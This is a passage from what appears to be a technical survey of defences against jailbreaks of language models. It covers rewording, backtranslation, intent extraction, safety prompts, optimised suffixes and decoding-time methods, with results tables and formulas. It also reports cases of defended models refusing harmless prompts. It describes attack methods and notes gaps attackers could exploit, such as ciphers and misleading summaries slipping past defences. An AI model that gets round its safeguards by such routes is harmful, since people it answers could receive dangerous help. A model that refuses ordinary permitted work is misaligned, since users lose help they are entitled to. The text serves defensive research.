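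Retokenization keeps every character but changes how the text is divided into tokens. A common type of tokenizer starts with small pieces and merges those that often occur together. Retokenization skips some of these merges at random, so a word that is normally one token, such as "parcel", might become "par" and "cel". This disrupts a suffix that an automated search has built from particular tokens. It also preserves the misspellings in the example, although it splits them into pieces that were rare in the model's training data. The operator needs control over the tokenizer, which a company renting a model through a text interface usually lacks.

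In *SAID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both methods and their own on three older open models. A language-model judge scored the harmfulness of answers from 1 (safe) to 5, averaged here over six attacks. Another judge graded answers to 800 harmless prompts from 1 to 5, where higher is better.

| Defence | Vicuna 7B: harm | Vicuna 7B: quality | Llama 2 7B: harm | Llama 2 7B: quality | Guanaco 13B: harm | Guanaco 13B: quality |
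|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.34 | 3.84 | 1.55 | 4.06 | 4.16 | 3.66 |
| Paraphrasing | 2.73 | 3.71 | 1.08 | 3.85 | 2.67 | 3.38 |
| Retokenization | 3.12 | 3.32 | 1.13 | 3.27 | 2.36 | 3.08 |
| SAID | 1.05 | 3.76 | 1.03 | 4.00 | 1.27 | 3.39 |

Retokenization lowered quality more than paraphrasing on all three models, even though it changes no characters. Unfamiliar token boundaries evidently make ordinary text harder for these models to process. The harm scores also combine attacks with very different results. On Vicuna, paraphrasing reduced the score for GCG from 4.80 to 1.86, but the score for AutoDAN, whose prompts are readable, fell only from 4.86 to 3.26.

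### Backtranslation: guessing the request from the answer

Backtranslation works from the model's draft answer, which an attacker can influence only indirectly. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, describe the following procedure:

1. The chatbot drafts an answer to the original prompt. If the draft is a refusal, the system returns a standard refusal and stops.
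2. A second model reads the draft, but not the prompt, and guesses what request it answers. If several requests would fit, its instructions tell it to choose the most harmful.
3. The chatbot answers the guessed request.
4. If the chatbot refuses the guessed request, the system refuses the original prompt. Otherwise, the user receives the draft from step 1.

For the spelling request, the draft is the corrected sentence. The second model might wrongly guess that the user asked for a sentence about a parcel. The chatbot has no reason to refuse the guessed request, so the user still receives the corrected sentence.

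The second step removes a jailbreak's disguise. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the attack hid a request to plan a theft inside a role-play. The paraphrasing defence kept both the role-play and the demand that the answer begin by agreeing to help, and the model complied. Backtranslation reduced the request to "Steal from a high-value target", which the model refused. Backtranslation therefore depends on the model refusing plainly worded harmful requests, and it offers little protection to a model without safety training.

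A bad guess can cause a false refusal, so the system also checks whether the guess fits the draft. It calculates the average log-probability of the draft's first N tokens, o₁…o_N, given the guessed request S′:

fit = (1/N) × Σ log p(oᵢ | S′, o₁…oᵢ₋₁)

If the fit is below −2.0, the system ignores the guess and returns the draft. This threshold corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. Without this check, backtranslation lowered Vicuna's score from 6.80 to 6.11 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 harmless prompts with answers graded from 1 to 10. With the check, the score was 6.34, and the ASR for PAIR stayed at 6%.

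The check also gives attacks a way through, because the system releases a harmful draft if no guess fits it well. An answer in cipher might not fit any guess well, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guessing model may not handle ciphers.

They compared three defences on 50 harmful requests, using attack prompts that were not designed to get around the defences. The ASRs below are for Vicuna (13 billion parameters), as judged by GPT-4. Quality is the average MT-Bench grade.

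| Defence | GCG ASR | PAIR ASR | AutoDAN ASR | Vicuna quality | Llama 2 quality | GPT-3.5 quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 96% | 6.80 | 7.36 | 8.71 |
| SmoothLLM | 8% | 24% | 76% | 5.89 | 5.81 | 7.35 |
| Paraphrasing | 16% | 20% | 70% | 6.69 | 7.23 | 8.43 |
| Backtranslation | 2% | 6% | 4% | 6.34 | 7.26 | 8.60 |

SmoothLLM reduced quality by 0.9 to 1.6 points because the model answers damaged prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing and backtranslation have little effect on quality. This holds for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but on Vicuna backtranslation lowered quality by 0.46 points, about four times as much as paraphrasing did. Backtranslation gives the user either the original draft or a refusal, so most of this loss must come from false refusals. If a refusal scores about 1, roughly six refusals among the 80 prompts would explain the loss.

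The judge graded answers from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a jailbreak, so the ASRs exclude some partly harmful answers. Backtranslation was much weaker when PAIR could query the defended system during its search. PAIR's ASR on Vicuna rose from 6% to 44%, although paraphrasing and SmoothLLM did worse still, at 96% and 98%.

In 2026, Hong and colleagues tested backtranslation on newer models and found very different results for quality. On six hosted models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, it reduced ASR from 26.5% to 4.6%. But accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 78.5 percentage points, from 89.2% to about 11%, which is worse than guessing among four options. On five small open models, ASR fell from 37.9% to 10.3% and accuracy fell by 58.7 points.

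False refusals cannot explain these losses, because refusals of the multiple-choice questions rose by only 5.3 points on the hosted models and 10.9 points on the open ones. In the published procedure, the system returns the original draft for every question it does not refuse, so accuracy should not fall much further than refusals rise. Hong and colleagues' version therefore probably returned the answer to the guessed request instead. A model that sees only a draft such as "B" cannot reconstruct the question or its options. If so, the result shows a risk of answering reconstructed prompts and does not measure the quality of the original method.

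### SAID: extracting the intent and testing it

SAID (safety-aware intent defence) checks the prompt without needing a draft answer. The chatbot itself first summarises what the user wants, with instructions to ignore stories, examples and formatting tricks. The system splits prompts of more than 500 tokens into segments and summarises each one. It then adds a short prefix, such as "Can I", to each summary and sends it to the chatbot. If the chatbot refuses any of them, the system refuses the whole request. Otherwise, the chatbot answers the original prompt.

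The spelling request would pass because a question such as "Can I correct the spelling of a sentence?" is harmless. The chatbot would then receive the original text with its four misspellings. SAID's summary loses a lot of information, but this affects a harmless user only if the summary triggers a refusal.

The prefix π comes from a search through 50 candidates for each model:

π* = the candidate with the highest A_safe(π), provided that A_benign(π) ≥ τ

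A_safe is the share of harmful test prompts that the model refuses with the prefix in place, A_benign is the share of harmless ones that it answers usefully, and τ is the lowest acceptable value of A_benign. On Guanaco, the short and neutral "Can I" did well on both measures. With the wordier "Could you explain…", the model refused far fewer harmful requests, and an opening about feeling sad made its answers to harmless requests worse. Chen and colleagues call SAID training-free because the model's weights do not change, but an operator has to repeat this search for each new model.

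Refusing a whole prompt when the model refuses any one intent in it helps when the prompt mixes harmful and harmless intents, but it also makes false refusals more likely in long prompts. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless intents, independently of one another, a prompt with five harmless intents has a 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, chance of being refused.

The harm scores in the table above are close to the minimum of 1 on all three models. Quality fell slightly on Vicuna and Llama 2 and more on Guanaco, where SAID did no better than paraphrasing. Splitting long prompts helped most against DeepInception, an attack that spreads a request across several layers of fiction, because a single summary often missed the harmful purpose. An attacker can also influence the summary, because the chatbot writes it from a prompt that contains the attacker's text. If the summary leaves out the harmful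 part, the jailbreak reaches the chatbot unchanged.

### AlcaTRAz: learned punctuation

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's words and inserts punctuation among them. It uses a fixed rule to choose positions by how far through the prompt they are, then adds characters before, after or around the token at each one. A question such as "How long should I boil an egg?" might become "!!! How long [should" I boil an;~ egg?". People and models can usually still read the result, but the extra characters may disrupt a jailbreak that depends on a precise format. Unlike SmoothLLM, AlcaTRAz makes the same changes every time and needs only one call to the model.

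Genetic programming finds the rule. The search starts with 50 random rules, tests them on jailbreak prompts, then combines and modifies the best to produce the next generation. It looks for the rule R that maximises

− Σ J(M(T_R(pᵢ)), gᵢ) − λ × Σ (|T_R(pᵢ)| − |pᵢ|) / |pᵢ|

T_R(pᵢ) is jailbreak prompt i after the rule has altered it, M is the model and gᵢ is the attacker's goal. J is a judge's score from 0 to 10 for how far the answer fulfils that goal. The second term penalises rules that lengthen prompts, and the vertical bars denote length in tokens.

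This formula doesn't reward good answers to harmless prompts. Reš and colleagues rely on the length penalty and a cap on insertions to protect them. With their settings, however, the penalty is almost zero, so nearly all the protection comes from the cap. The cap allows a prompt to grow by 60%, and λ is 0.01, so the penalty for the largest permitted insertion is 0.006 points per prompt, while one step on the judge's scale is worth a full point.

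Short, harmless questions still got answers that were almost as good. On 1,120 questions from the website Quora, the average grade fell from 8.62 to 8.35 out of 10. The test did not include programming or long documents, where stray brackets and semicolons could do more damage. In the spelling example, the rule could put a bracket inside the quoted sentence, and the chatbot would have to decide whether the user wanted it there.

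Reš and colleagues tested one rule on 33 open models with 22 kinds of attack. It cut the average harm score from 6.65 to 4.48, and the share of seriously harmful answers (those scoring 8 to 10) from 49.8% to 26.9%. The rule worked least well against a random-search attack that optimises a suffix, where the median score fell only from 10 to 8.

All the attack prompts in the test came from attackers who did not know about the defence. The researchers acknowledge this and claim no protection against someone who knows the rule, which is the same for every prompt. The test also included no new attack methods, because the search for the rule had used the same 22 on other harmful requests. The paper does not compare the rule with the same amount of random punctuation, so it is unclear whether learning the rule helped.

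### When rewording removes the warning signs

Rewording can also make a model less safe. In Chen and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing increased the harm score for DeepInception from 3.68 to 3.88 on the smaller Vicuna and from 3.14 to 3.46 on the larger one. Retokenization increased the larger model's score for PAIR from 3.20 to 3.82. Wang and colleagues found that one handwritten jailbreak succeeded more often on Vicuna with paraphrasing or SmoothLLM than with no defence. With AlcaTRAz, the model occasionally gave harmful help where it had refused without the defence.

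One likely reason is that a model's refusals depend partly on warning signs, such as blunt words or a familiar jailbreak format, and a paraphraser tends to remove them. In the theft example, it changed the attacker's "steal" to "acquire". Retokenization might similarly break up a word that the model associates with danger. None of these papers tested this explanation directly, and some of the increases are small enough to be chance. Still, an operator cannot assume that rewording an attack never makes it more dangerous.

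### Reminders, examples and priorities

Added text avoids this problem because the model still sees everything the user wrote. A safety instruction can make a refusal more likely without any change to the model. Four well-known methods differ in what they add:

- A self-reminder tells the model to behave responsibly and not to produce harmful content, usually in text placed around the user's message.
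- In-context defence (ICD) adds one or more example conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.
- Goal prioritisation tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict.
- Intention analysis asks the model to work out the purpose of the request before answering it.

With intention analysis, the model examines the purpose in the course of answering, whereas SAID tests each extracted purpose in a separate query.

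*Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with its own, SAGE, on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Harm is again a model judge's score from 1 to 5, averaged over seven attacks, and quality is a grade from 1 to 5 on harmless prompts.

| Defence | Gemma 2: harm | Qwen2.5: harm | Llama 3.1: harm | Gemma 2: quality | Qwen2.5: quality | Llama 3.1: quality |
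|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 3.68 | 3.20 | 4.70 | 4.58 | 4.56 |
| Self-reminder | 3.06 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 4.57 | 4.54 | 4.50 |
| ICD | 3.67 | 2.53 | 1.71 | 4.60 | 4.47 | 3.76 |
| Intention analysis | 2.63 | 2.27 | 1.89 | 4.29 | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| Goal prioritisation | 1.45 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| SAGE | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 4.42 | 4.39 | 4.44 |

Self-reminders reduced answer quality only slightly but left Gemma 2 with a harm score above 3. Goal prioritisation was much safer, but it made answers worse on every model. On Llama 3.1, it also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, from 75% to 51%, while accuracy on school-level maths problems barely changed. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model mistook some MMLU questions for harmful requests. This seems plausible, since MMLU covers subjects such as medicine and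 computer security.

An instruction to watch for harm applies to every prompt, including harmless ones, so it can make a model too cautious with those as well. Intention analysis had this effect on Llama 2, which was already cautious. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it brought the model's harm score down to 1.00, the best possible, but quality fell from 4.06 to 2.41. Goal prioritisation also increased over-refusal on all four models tested in *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024).

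### Competing with the user's text

The model receives the safety text and the user's message together, and a jailbreak can contain instructions that contradict the safety text. Which has more influence depends on the attack. On GPT-3.5, Zhou and colleagues found that self-reminders reduced the ASR for GCG from 74% to 18%, and ICD reduced it to 1%. For an attack that combines several handwritten techniques, the ASR was 90% without a defence, stayed there with a self-reminder or goal prioritisation, and rose to 93% with ICD.

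How well a reminder works also depends on whether the model recognises the request as harmful. On Llama 3.1, self-reminders reduced the harm score for AutoDAN from 3.00 to 1.24. The score for CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, fell only from 4.60 to 3.74. A reminder to avoid harmful content may have little effect if the model treats the whole prompt as code to complete.

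The effect also depends on the model's general ability. Self-reminders, ICD and goal prioritisation each cut GPT-3.5's average ASR over ten attacks roughly in half, from 41% to between 19% and 23%. On Mistral 7B, the average fell only from 76% to between 65% and 71%, and on Vicuna from 64% to between 55% and 61%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-3.5's better understanding of safety instructions. If they are right, more capable models should benefit more from added text, although the models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

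Results for the same method can also differ greatly between papers. Goal prioritisation performed nearly as well as SAGE in Ding and colleagues' tests. In Reš and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average harm score only from 6.65 to 5.98 out of 10 and lowered the grade for harmless questions from 8.62 to 5.70. It increased the share of near-refusals from 6% to 32%, but also the share of the most harmful answers, from 50% to 55%. The two papers used different models and attacks, so both results may be correct, but an operator would have to test the method on their own system.

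### SAGE: judging the request first

SAGE, short for self-aware guard enhancement, builds on the finding that models often fail to resist jailbreak prompts they can identify as harmful. When Ding and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 whether 500 jailbreak prompts were harmful, it correctly identified 84% of them. When they sent it the same kind of prompt as an ordinary request, it resisted only 8%. Llama 3.1 classified every DeepInception prompt as harmful but resisted only 34% of them.

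SAGE therefore adds two sets of instructions before the user's message:

answer = model(analysis instructions + response instructions + user's message)

The analysis instructions tell the model to look for stated or implied harmful content, then to break a complicated task into parts and check whether any part is harmful. The response instructions tell it to refuse with a set phrase and a reason if it finds harm, and otherwise to help. The model does not have to write out its analysis, so users with harmless requests see an ordinary answer.

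Ding and colleagues looked for traces of the gap inside the models. They reduced each model's final internal state to two dimensions and plotted it for different kinds of prompt. Plain harmful requests and harmless ones formed separate groups. Jailbreak prompts lay closer to the harmless group, but adding an instruction to judge the request moved them back towards the harmful one. In a second test, they deleted words from the prompt one at a time to find the 15 that most influenced the output. For Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the overlap between these words and the original harmful request rose from 0.16 to 0.33 when the model had to judge the prompt instead of answering it. Both results fit the idea that a jailbreak draws the model's attention to the task and away from its purpose, but they are only correlations.

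SAGE had the lowest harm scores in the table and a smaller effect on quality than goal prioritisation or intention analysis. Ding and colleagues also report an average defence success rate of 99%, but they measured it with a keyword judge. SAGE instructs the model to begin refusals with "I cannot assist with this request", which makes them easy for such a judge to detect.

The same problem affects their test of whether both sets of instructions are necessary. When they removed the response instructions on Gemma 2, the average keyword ASR for two attacks rose from 0% to 87%, which they describe as severe failure. But CodeAttack, one of the two, had a harm score of only 1.16 out of 5 despite a keyword ASR of 86%. Most of the answers counted as successful attacks were probably harmless text without a refusal phrase, such as an analysis of the request. The other attack became more dangerous,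 with a harm score of 2.94, so the response instructions seem to help, though less than one would conclude from the keyword ASR alone.

SAGE's exact wording seems to matter little. Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the instructions twice, and the harm scores for the same two attacks stayed between 1.00 and 1.13 on all three models.

### Optimised text: RPO and PAT

A computer can also search for the safety text. RPO (robust prompt optimisation) learns a suffix that the operator adds to every prompt. It uses the same kind of gradient-guided search as GCG, with the opposite aim. In simplified form, it looks for the text s that solves

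minimise over s: Σₓ maxₐ [ −log p(r | x, a, s) ]

where x is a harmful request, a is a jailbreak from the training set and r is a safe reply such as a refusal. The expression in brackets is the loss, which is small when the safe reply is likely. For each request, the inner step finds the jailbreak with the largest loss, meaning the one that currently works best. The outer step changes tokens in s to make the safe reply more likely against that jailbreak, and the search repeats.

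Suppose the training set has three jailbreaks, and with the current suffix the model gives the safe reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05. The losses are about 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0, so the search tries to reduce the third. Minimising the average loss instead could leave one jailbreak highly effective if the others failed.

This formula has the same gap as AlcaTRAz's, since a suffix that made the model refuse everything would score very well. PAT (prompt adversarial tuning) adds a term for harmless requests. It learns text that goes before the user's message and minimises a weighted sum:

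α × [−log p(helpful answer | harmless request, s)] + (1 − α) × [−log p(refusal | attacked request, s)]

The first part penalises text that makes good answers to harmless requests less likely, and α sets the weight of this penalty. During training, PAT alternates between improving the attack and improving the defence, so it trains the safety text against attacks that adapt to it.

Both objectives depend on one model's probabilities and a limited set of attacks. A string of tokens that makes refusal likely in one model may have little effect on another, just as GCG suffixes do not always transfer. The search also provides no direct protection against jailbreaks outside its training set. If every training attack is a role-play, for example, the resulting text may counteract role-play but do nothing about a request disguised as code.

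Hong and colleagues tested RPO on five open models and found that its effect varied widely between attacks. It reduced ASR by 36.2 percentage points for GPTFuzzer, which mutates handwritten jailbreaks, and by the same amount for an attack that supplies examples of compliance. For four other attacks, including GCG and one based on persuasion, ASR rose by 14.6 to 25.5 points. Even without an attack, adding RPO's text changed the model's answer from safe to harmful for 19.5% of the harmful requests. These figures come from the answer-only judge, the least favourable to RPO of the three they used.

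Safety text in ordinary language may transfer better. Zhou and colleagues' method, ICAG, sets up a contest between two language models. One uses successful jailbreaks to improve those that failed. The other analyses why attacks succeeded and writes safety instructions to prevent them, and also uses harmless prompts that the defended model wrongly refused. The contest runs for up to ten rounds and produces instructions that an operator can give to any model.

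On average, ASR was only 2.9 points higher when a model used instructions developed for another model, but some increases were larger. GPT-3.5's ASR was 0.7% with its own instructions, 1.2% with Llama 3's, 6.8% with Mistral's and 12.1% with Vicuna's. Mistral's ASR stayed between 56% and 61% with every set of instructions, including its own. In these tests, ASR depended more on which model was being protected than on which model the instructions were developed for.

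## Changing token probabilities as the answer is written

Decoding defences adjust token probabilities directly, rather than influencing them through a safety reminder. SafeDecoding is an early example that later papers often use for comparison. Its main weakness is that it controls only the first two tokens of an answer. Several newer methods act on the later tokens.

### SafeDecoding

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked at the probabilities for the first token of an answer when a GCG suffix had jailbroken Vicuna. "Sure" was by far the most likely, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, were still among the most likely tokens. A defence therefore only has to raise one of these refusal tokens above the rest.

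SafeDecoding uses a second model, called the expert, to determine which tokens' probabilities to change. Xu and colleagues had the original model answer 36 harmful queries from 18 categories twice each, and kept the answers that GPT-4 classified as refusals. They then made the expert by training a copy of the original model on these refusals, of which there were at most 72. The training adjusts only a small set of added weights and takes less than a minute.

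The original model writes the refusals used to train the expert, so that the two models phrase things the same way. An expert trained on public data might give higher probability to different opening words even for harmless questions, and combining its probabilities with the original model's could then produce ungrammatical text.

The expert makes a poor chatbot by itself. On MT-Bench it scored 3.46 out of 10, against 6.70 for the original Vicuna, because it refused many harmless prompts. SafeDecoding therefore uses it only for the first m tokens of each answer:

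1. Both models read the prompt and the answer so far, and each ranks the possible next tokens by probability.
2. The system compares the top k tokens on the two lists, increasing k until the lists share at least c tokens. The shared tokens become the candidates.
3. For each candidate x, it combines the original model's probability p(x) with the expert's probability p′(x):

   P(x) = p(x) + α × [p′(x) − p(x)]

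4. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1, then picks a token with the usual decoding rule.

The original model writes the rest of the answer alone. In the main experiments, m was 2, c was 5 and α was 3, and the system always picked the token with the highest value.

Suppose c is 3, the original model's list begins "Sure, Here, I, As", and the expert's begins "I, Sorry, As, Sure". The top three tokens on each list share only "I". The top four share "Sure", "I" and "As", so these become the candidates. Tokens near the top of only one list, such as "Here", are not candidates.

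Setting α = 0 gives the original model's probability, and α = 1 gives the expert's. Setting α = 3 goes well past the expert's probability, to 3p′ − 2p. The table shows the effect in two invented cases, each with one token that begins a compliant answer and one that begins a refusal.

| Case | Original: comply | Original: refuse | Expert: comply | Expert: refuse | Result: comply | Result: refuse |
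|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | −1.50 | 2.45 |
| Borderline harmless request | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The jailbreak fails, as intended. In the borderline case, both models are more likely to comply than refuse, but the expert leans somewhat more towards refusal than the original does. The formula triples this difference, so refusal wins by a wide margin. With α = 3, refusal wins whenever the expert's margin in favour of complying is less than two-thirds of the original model's. Here the original's margin is 0.85, so the expert's would have to be above about 0.57 for complying to win, and it is only 0.35.

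The jailbreak case also produces a negative value, which cannot be a probability. Dividing both values by their sum does not fix this, because it gives −1.58 and 2.58. The paper gives no rule for negative values. The omission does not matter if the system always picks the highest value and the sum is positive. An operator who wants to draw tokens at random needs a rule, such as setting negative values to zero.

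### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Xu and colleagues tested the defence on the 7-billion-parameter versions of both models. The table gives ASR according to a keyword judge. SAP30 is a collection of semi-automatically written attack prompts, and the templates are handwritten jailbreaks from the internet.

| Attack | Vicuna: no defence | Vicuna: SafeDecoding | Llama 2: no defence | Llama 2: SafeDecoding |
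|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Templates | 40% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

A model judge's scores were consistent with the results for Vicuna, with average harm below 1.5 out of 5 for every attack. More attacks succeeded against the expert alone than against the combination, with an ASR of 18% for PAIR, so moving token probabilities beyond the expert's seems to help. Asking the expert to classify prompts as harmful or harmless worked much worse. 70% of AutoDAN attacks still succeeded on Vicuna, so the expert's token probabilities were evidently more useful for defence than its classifications.

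The defence was less effective on Dolphin, a model whose developer had removed its safety training. PAIR's ASR fell only from 82% to 64%, and DeepInception still succeeded every time. The researchers had to give Dolphin special instructions to refuse before it produced any refusals for training the expert.

The next table compares the defences on answer quality, measured by MT-Bench score, and on time per token relative to the undefended model. Self-examination prompts the model to judge whether its finished answer is harmful, and blocks the answer if the model judges that it is.

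| Defence | Vicuna: quality | Llama 2: quality | Vicuna: time | Llama 2: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.70 | 6.38 | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| SafeDecoding | 6.63 | 6.07 | 1.07× | 1.03× |
| ICD | 6.81 | 3.96 | 1.01× | 1.01× |
| Self-examination | 6.48 | 1.31 | 1.18× | 1.45× |
| Paraphrasing | 5.76 | 5.52 | 1.80× | 2.15× |

SafeDecoding lowered quality by about 1% on Vicuna and 5% on Llama 2, where the other defences did much more damage. It added only 3% to 7% to the time per token, because the expert runs for only two tokens. But MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks, so we can infer little from its scores about borderline requests like the one in the worked example.

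Later tests on other models were less favourable. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared SafeDecoding with its own method. On Qwen2-7B, SafeDecoding cut the average ASR over seven attacks from 68% to 13%, but answer quality fell from 4.34 to 3.92 out of 5. On a version of Llama 3 8B without safety training, it cut ASR from 63% to 3%, but quality fell from 4.36 to 2.74 and accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3% to 23.4%, about the level of guessing. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the test itself, since a simple self-reminder also reduced accuracy to 37.6% while improving the quality score. On two models of about 70 billion parameters, also without safety training, SafeDecoding left ASR at 71% and 79%.

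### Why the opening does not decide the rest

In 31 of 250 responses, or about 12%, the model with SafeDecoding first refused a harmful request and then complied with it. Xu and colleagues call these cases rare and give one example, Guanaco's response to a DeepInception prompt. The model apologised and said it could not write the layered story requested in the prompt, but then offered a general overview and began to describe the first layer.

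A keyword judge tends to miss responses that apologise and then comply, because it counts the apology as a refusal. For DeepInception on Guanaco, the keyword-based attack success rate was only 2%, but the average harm score was 2.54 out of 5. The harm score for the same attack on Vicuna was 1.08.

After the first two tokens, the original model writes the rest of the answer with the full jailbreak prompt still in its context. Starting with a refusal makes further refusal more likely, but the model could still switch to the attacker's task at each new sentence. If the chance of switching were 1% per sentence, the model would switch in about 11% of twelve-sentence answers.

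Some openings also do little to determine whether the model refuses. Wang and colleagues forced answers to 100 jailbreak prompts to begin with particular words. Starting with "I'm" reduced ASR from 85% to 19% on Qwen2 and from 85% to 38% on Vicuna, but starting with "As" reduced it only to 83% on Vicuna. "As" can lead equally well to "As an AI, I cannot help with that" or "As requested, here is the plan".

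The original model's freedom after the first few tokens may also explain how SafeDecoding keeps its quality on ordinary prompts, even though its expert refuses so many of them. If the formula starts the answer to a harmless question with "As" or "I", the original model can still go on to give a helpful answer. Controlling more tokens would restrict the model on harmless prompts as well as on attacks. Using the expert throughout would also be slower, and Xu and colleagues found that controlling more than two tokens made little further difference to ASR or harm scores on Vicuna.

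Two tokens may cover even less in a reasoning model, which writes out its working first, so that the answer itself starts much later.

### SecDecoding: a signal from two small models

SecDecoding adjusts the probabilities for longer and replaces the large expert with two small models. One is an ordinary model with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the other is a copy trained to refuse harmful requests. The difference between their token probabilities is the effect of the safety training, and the system applies this difference to the large model. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) also uses a smaller model, since earlier methods generally need an expert about as large as the model they protect.

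SecDecoding works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At step t, it calculates

new logits = large model's logits + αₜ × (small expert's logits − small base model's logits)

Converting the new logits into probabilities always gives values between 0 and 1, which avoids SafeDecoding's negative numbers. The strength αₜ also changes from token to token:

αₜ = 10 × (1 − e^(−10dₜ)) × e^(−0.05(t − 1))

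Here dₜ measures how far the two small models disagree about a list of tokens typical of refusals. If they agree completely, dₜ is 0 and the system doesn't change the large model's probabilities. The last factor weakens the signal as the answer grows. At full disagreement, its strength is about 10 for the first token, 3.7 for the 21st and 0.07 for the 101st. In practice the signal fades sooner, because the small models disagree less once a refusal is under way.

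The first factor rises very quickly, so it offers little protection to borderline requests. With the probabilities from the borderline case above, the small models' disagreement about the refusal token is 0.25. That already produces a strength of about 9.2, and the refusal token leads by an even wider margin than with SafeDecoding. Harmless users therefore depend on the training to keep the small expert from becoming too cautious, which is why Wang and colleagues added 18 harmless questions with ordinary answers to the 36 harmful queries that SafeDecoding uses.

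SecDecoding reduced the average ASR to 1% on Qwen2-7B and 3% on the Llama 3 8B model without safety training. On the two larger models, where SafeDecoding had little effect, ASR fell from 88% to 8% and from 90% to 12%. These scores come from keyword matching, so they could miss answers that begin with a refusal and later comply.

Quality on Qwen2-7B barely changed, falling from 4.34 to 4.32. For Llama 3 8B, the paper reports an average of 3.795, but the five grades behind it average 4.20, compared with 4.36 without the defence. The same model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 51.9% to 43.2%.

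Running two extra models slowed SecDecoding to 68% and 32% of normal speed on the larger models. Speculative decoding can recover this loss by having the small expert draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together instead of producing them one by one. This raised the speeds to 151% and 100% of normal. But the undefended models in the comparison did not use speculative decoding, which would probably have made them faster too.

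### RAIN: checking the text and going back

RAIN can discard harmful text before it becomes part of the answer. It needs no second model and no training, because the model judges its own writing. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, describe a search that starts again for each short run of tokens:

1. The model proposes several ways to continue the text so far.
2. The search follows the most promising one, and the model judges whether the resulting text is harmful. A verdict of "harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. The model judges twice, with the two options in a different order, to cancel out any habit of choosing the first.
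3. The system records the score, extends the search with further continuations, returns to the starting point and tries again.
4. When the continuation that the search has visited most often scores well enough, or the search reaches its limit, RAIN adds that continuation to the answer.

At each branch, the search follows the option with the highest value of

v + 2 × p × √N / (1 + n)

where v is the option's average score so far, p is the model's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all the options. The second term favours likely continuations that the search has not yet explored much.

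Suppose one continuation has a probability of 0.7, three visits and an average score of −0.5, while another has a probability of 0.2, one visit and a score of +0.5. Their values are 0.2 and 0.9, so the search follows the less likely but safer continuation. Ordinary decoding would probably have chosen the first and kept it.

This works only if the model can recognise harmful text. On a set of sensitive questions, self-evaluation was right 52% of the time for LLaMA 7B, barely better than chance, but 81% for LLaMA 30B and 98% for Llama 2 70B. The safety gains also grew with model size. The share of harmless answers rose from 82% to 97% on LLaMA 30B, with no loss of helpfulness, but only from 64% to 69% on LLaMA 7B. Having the 30B model choose the best of 500 complete answers gave 88%, so guiding the search was more effective than generating more answers.

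Against GCG suffixes made for each model, the defence followed the same pattern:

| Model | No defence | RAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 86% | 72% |
| Vicuna 13B | 83% | 38% |
| Vicuna 33B | 94% | 19% |

The attacker had optimised these suffixes against the model without RAIN, and Li and colleagues do not claim that RAIN withstands adaptive attacks. Generation also took about four times as long on the large models where RAIN worked best. A much stronger model would probably judge its own text more accurately, but these tests cannot confirm this because they used models from 2023.

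### SafeNudge: a hidden correction

SafeNudge lets the model write normally until a classifier detects unsafe text. SafeNudge then inserts a short hidden message, written in the model's voice, saying that the answer was about to become unsafe and that the rest should be safe. The model continues from there, so the user may get general information about a crime instead of instructions for it.

The default classifier is a small neural network that reads the model's internal state for the latest token. The model already computes this state during generation, so the classifier adds little computation. *SAFENUDGE* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) also tried WildGuard, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful text. The operator sets the threshold for stepping in. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also interrupts more harmless answers.

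In the preprint *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025), the system repeats the last few visible tokens after the hidden message so that the text reads smoothly for the user. It allows only one correction per answer, because more could slow generation down.

The researchers simulated a successful jailbreak by forcing Llama 3.1 8B to begin its answers to 260 harmful requests with a phrase agreeing to help. The table compares the small classifier with self-reflection, which acts on the finished answer. The researchers used Llama Guard to classify answers as safe or unsafe, and measured instruction following as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

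| Defence | Unsafe answers | Instruction following | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 60.8% | 0.226 |
| SafeNudge | 25.0% | 55.0% | 0.295 |
| Self-reflection | 13.1% | 48.5% | 4.608 |

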